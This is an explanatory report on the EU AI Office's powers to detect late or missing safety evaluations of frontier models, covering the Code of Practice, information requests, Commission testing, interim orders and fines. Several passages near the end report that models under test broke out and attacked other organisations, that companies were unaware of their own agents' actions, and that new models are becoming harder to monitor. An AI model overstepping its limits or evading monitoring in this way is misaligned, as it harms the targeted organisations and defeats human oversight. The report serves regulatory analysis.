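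Evaluating a model again can be useful even when nobody can recall it. If the hypothetical provider had published the model's weights and discovered a new danger in March 2027, it could warn the makers of vulnerable software, release tools for detecting attacks and stop distributing copies. It could also avoid publishing a stronger model with the same weakness. These steps would reduce the harm, though they may not make the risk acceptable.

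Testing before publication matters more for open weights, because the provider cannot correct a mistake later by switching the model off. Evaluators therefore have to allow for years of improvements by outsiders. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by hosting the model for six months, watching how customers use it, and publishing the weights only after another full assessment.

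## What providers do and what the AI Office can check

A provider that follows the Code sends its Framework and Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders can rarely see whether it kept to the Code's timetable. They can read the provider's public safety policy and compare a model's release date with the date of its system card, the public document that describes how the provider tested the model. The AI Office can demand the records behind the policy and the system card.

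### Who signed the Safety and Security chapter

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, and that Meta did not. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has accepted the same evaluation timetable as OpenAI.

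Under the guidelines, a non-signatory such as Meta can expect more requests for information and access. One practical reason is that the AI Office may have no Framework listing the company's trigger points and no Model Report with a due date, so officials can't tell from their own files whether the company has missed a deadline and have to ask.

Companies that sign can still face questions from the Commission. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, says the Commission sent binding requests to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

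### What three companies promised in 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the Code was finished. The table uses Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Companies can rewrite these policies at any time, so the table shows roughly where each company stood when the Code appeared and may not match what they promise in late 2026.

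| Moment in the Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training: lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points | Comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | No fixed interval; "Critical" capabilities require safeguards during development | Regular evaluation of the strongest models, with no interval stated |
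| Before internal use: a judgement that risks are acceptable | Safeguards against misuse also cover internal users | Covers significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Review before large-scale internal use if the model reaches certain research-automation thresholds |
| Before release: full assessment | Preliminary check, then a comprehensive assessment if the model is notably more capable | Evaluation of every frontier model planned for external release | Review of the safety case if the model reaches a critical capability level |
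| Before a material update: full assessment | Same compute and six-month tests as during training | Covers significant new features and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Regular evaluation, with no interval stated |

Only Anthropic gave numerical thresholds, and the invented provider's December update would not have met them. The update raises total compute by 42%, far short of a fourfold increase unless the training was much more efficient than before, and comes only three months after the September release. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the provider could probably have shipped it after a preliminary check, whereas under Measure 7.6 of the Code it should plan a full assessment. OpenAI's rule has a different weakness, which is that the company has to test an update to discover that its gains were unexpectedly large.

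In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company later dropped both figures, as the Code's drafters dropped theirs.

A signatory with a loose public policy may still have a strict schedule, because the Framework it gives the AI Office may be a separate and more detailed document.

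### Release dates and system cards

In 2025, some developers published their test results on release day and others published them weeks later or not at all.

| Model | Release in 2025 | System or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as an experimental version | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None; OpenAI did not regard it as a frontier model | – |
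| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 22 May | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August | 7 August | None |

Only GPT-5 came out after the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, so the delays in the table were not breaches of Article 55. The delays do give an idea of how demanding the Code is. If these cards had been Model Reports, Google would have needed slightly more than the 15 business days the Code allows a provider acting in good faith, and xAI would have taken 30.

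The date a model card is published is weak evidence about the evaluations. A company may finish its tests before release and take a month to write them up, or publish a card on release day after a rushed week of testing. The missing card for GPT-4.1 is more revealing, because OpenAI left it out on the grounds that the model was not frontier. Under the Code, a provider cannot skip the Model Report for a model with systemic risk on those grounds.

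It is harder to find out how long outsiders had to test. METR had access to versions of OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks, or roughly 15 business days, before the model's release in April 2025. The Code gives 20 business days as an example.

### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq.

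The easiest way for the AI Office to find a late evaluation is to ask for dated test results, a log of every version, and the dates on which external evaluators received access. Officials can check these records without running the model. If the hypothetical provider's external evaluators first got the model on 20 August 2026 for a release on 1 September, the records would show that they had only eight business days to test it.

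The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, which is consistent with the date Mätzler gives (24 August) but not with the one Mondaq gives (29 August).

According to Euractiv, the safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, what access external evaluators receive, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. None of the reported questions is directly about when a company tested its model, though the one about external evaluators comes closest.

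Accounts of who received the requests differ. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that some providers did not get the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In November she said the requests had gone to all the main AI companies and that all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The often-quoted figure of more than 30 companies refers to separate requests about copyright and training data, according to both Euractiv and Mondaq.

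The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91 is stricter for model providers, who must supply what the Commission asks for. Euractiv describes a further request as the next step before a fine, so a provider that does not answer the first request may get a second chance.

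### The follow-up in November

On 6 November 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

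Officials could use the question about risk assessment to find a missing re-evaluation. If a company tells the Commission that it changed its assessment after July, they can check whether it sent an updated Model Report, and if it changed nothing, they can ask why.

But a provider can only answer a request with what it knows. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). If a company doesn't notice an incident, it won't re-evaluate its model because of it, and the AI Office won't find a gap in its records.

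Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) and Bot Mutiny, which both cite Euronews. The models were being tested when they broke out, so the companies have an obvious argument that the exclusion for testing before release applies. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would find it harder to demand the records about unreleased models that it needs to check evaluation during training and before internal use.

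### Tips from inside and from customers

The AI Office can ask about a missing evaluation only if it has some reason to suspect that one is missing. Three reporting tools opened in August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that one of them, the general complaints tool, excludes the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55, so members of the public cannot use it to report a company they suspect of skipping its safety tests.

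Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use the whistleblower tool, which lets them stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions. They are probably the best source on tests that a company skipped before letting its own staff use a model, since few outsiders would know the model existed.

Companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). Suppose a customer of the hypothetical provider finds in November that the model has started to answer requests it used to refuse. The customer cannot tell whether the provider reassessed the change, but the AI Office can use the complaint to ask about a specific version and date.

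The scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to risks. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

### The Commission's own evaluations

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to check the provider's compliance if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. A request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

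The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can ask for far more access than a customer gets, including the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot obstruct a long test with a slow connection. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, because the provider could otherwise see which questions the officials asked and prepare the model for the next round.

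When the European Commission appoints experts, it has to consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude anyone, but the rule could still complicate appointments, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working for the companies that make them. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without a separate selection procedure, but it still has to check their independence.

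An evaluation under Article 92 measures the model as it is when the Commission tests it, so by itself it provides little evidence of when the provider should have acted. Comparing versions can provide more. Suppose the invented provider releases its December update without reassessing the model, and the Commission tests the new version in January 2027. It scores 66% on the cyberattack tasks, compared with 52% in the September Model Report. The update may have made the model more dangerous, or the Commission's experts may have been better at drawing out its abilities.

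The experts can find out by running the September version with the same tools. If it scores about 53%, most of the gain came from the update, and the provider should have done a full assessment before releasing it. If it scores 65%, the update hardly mattered, and the August evaluation had underestimated the model. The Commission can make this comparison only if the provider has kept the old weights. Since the guidelines treat both versions as one model, a decision requesting access to the model can plausibly cover both.

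If the provider kept its checkpoints, officials could also test the copies from May and June and compare the results with its records.

In September 2026, the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has not announced any evaluation under Article 92. For now, the AI Office depends mostly on what companies tell it.

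### Measures and interim orders

Article 93 lets the Commission require changes, but it is poorly suited to dealing with a missing evaluation. Article 93(1)(a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the representatives that foreign providers must appoint. It does not mention Article 55. The Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, but only after its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

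The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, though that would be a drastic response to a six-month report submitted three weeks late. A structured dialogue, in which the provider offers to do the missing work, is more likely. The Commission can make commitments to mitigate a systemic risk legally binding, and a promise to test before the next update might count as such a commitment if it is tied to particular safeguards.

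The implementing act also lets the European Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it makes an initial finding that a provider has infringed the AI Act. These measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

This is the only one of these tools designed to stop a release before it happens. If a whistleblower reported on 25 August 2026 that the invented provider had tested nothing, the Commission could in principle block the launch on 1 September. It would need evidence of urgent danger as well as of the missing tests. The provider could argue that nobody can infringe Article 55 before placing a model on the market. It could also challenge the Commission's power to block the launch, because the Act allows the implementing act to set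 out arrangements for evaluations and fines but does not expressly mention interim bans on models. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether "arrangements" includes such bans.

### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

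The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, including by failing to evaluate a model as Article 55 requires. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 91 or gives a misleading answer, refuses access under Article 92, or disobeys a measure under Article 93. These procedural breaches are easier to prove. Deciding whether an evaluation in April was too early for a release in September takes judgement, but a provider has given a false answer if it claims to have tested in August and its logs contain no record of those tests.

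Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence. The company can also see the file, but normally only its outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted documents.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years start when the conduct ends. If failing to evaluate a released model counts as continuing, and the hypothetical provider carries out its overdue assessment on 1 March 2027, the period runs from that day to 1 March 2032. Each request for information restarts the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. A provider therefore gains little by waiting for the time limit on an early lapse to expire, and it has good reason to keep dated records of the tests it did run.

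By early December 2026, four months after the powers began, no fine, formal proceeding or order to restrict a model had become public. The requests are not findings of a breach, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. Virkkunen told reporters in November that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are possible (ECO).

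Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam told Help Net Security that corrective orders would outnumber major penalties in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. The Commission has made requests for four months without issuing a decision. That is not unusual for a regulator with new powers, but it leaves providers without an example of an evaluation that the Commission considers too late.

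Providers may be getting some guidance in private. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen has said the Commission advises companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. If that advice includes numbers, the Commission has not published them, so companies that don't receive the advice cannot plan around them.

### Which failures the AI Office could find

The table matches the main kinds of late or missing evaluation with the evidence most likely to expose them.

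| Failure | What could reveal it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No full assessment before release | A missing Model Report, or a request for dated results | A non-signatory may have no report to miss |
| Too little time for evaluators | Access dates, contracts and test logs | The Code's 20 business days are only an example |
| A skipped test during training | The provider's records, compared with the trigger points in its Framework | The Framework may name few trigger points |
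| No test before internal use | A whistleblower, or the provider's records of key decisions | Officials must first know about the model |
| No reassessment before an update | Version logs, complaints from customers, or tests of both versions | The provider may have judged the change immaterial |
| No six-month re-evaluation | The AI Office's own calendar | The provider decides whether an exception applies |

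The AI Office can most easily find failures tied to a date and a document, such as a missing Model Report. Tests skipped during training and internal use are the hardest to find, because the company that skipped them may have the only records.

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other organisations argue, according to Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

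Better testing capacity would help the Commission most in checking reported scores, since it could repeat a provider's tests and compare the results. It would help less in checking when the tests were run. A provider that first tested its model in October could report accurate scores but date them August. To detect this, the Commission would need evidence that the provider cannot easily alter, such as an external evaluator's logs or a fingerprint of the model's weights that the evaluator recorded before release.
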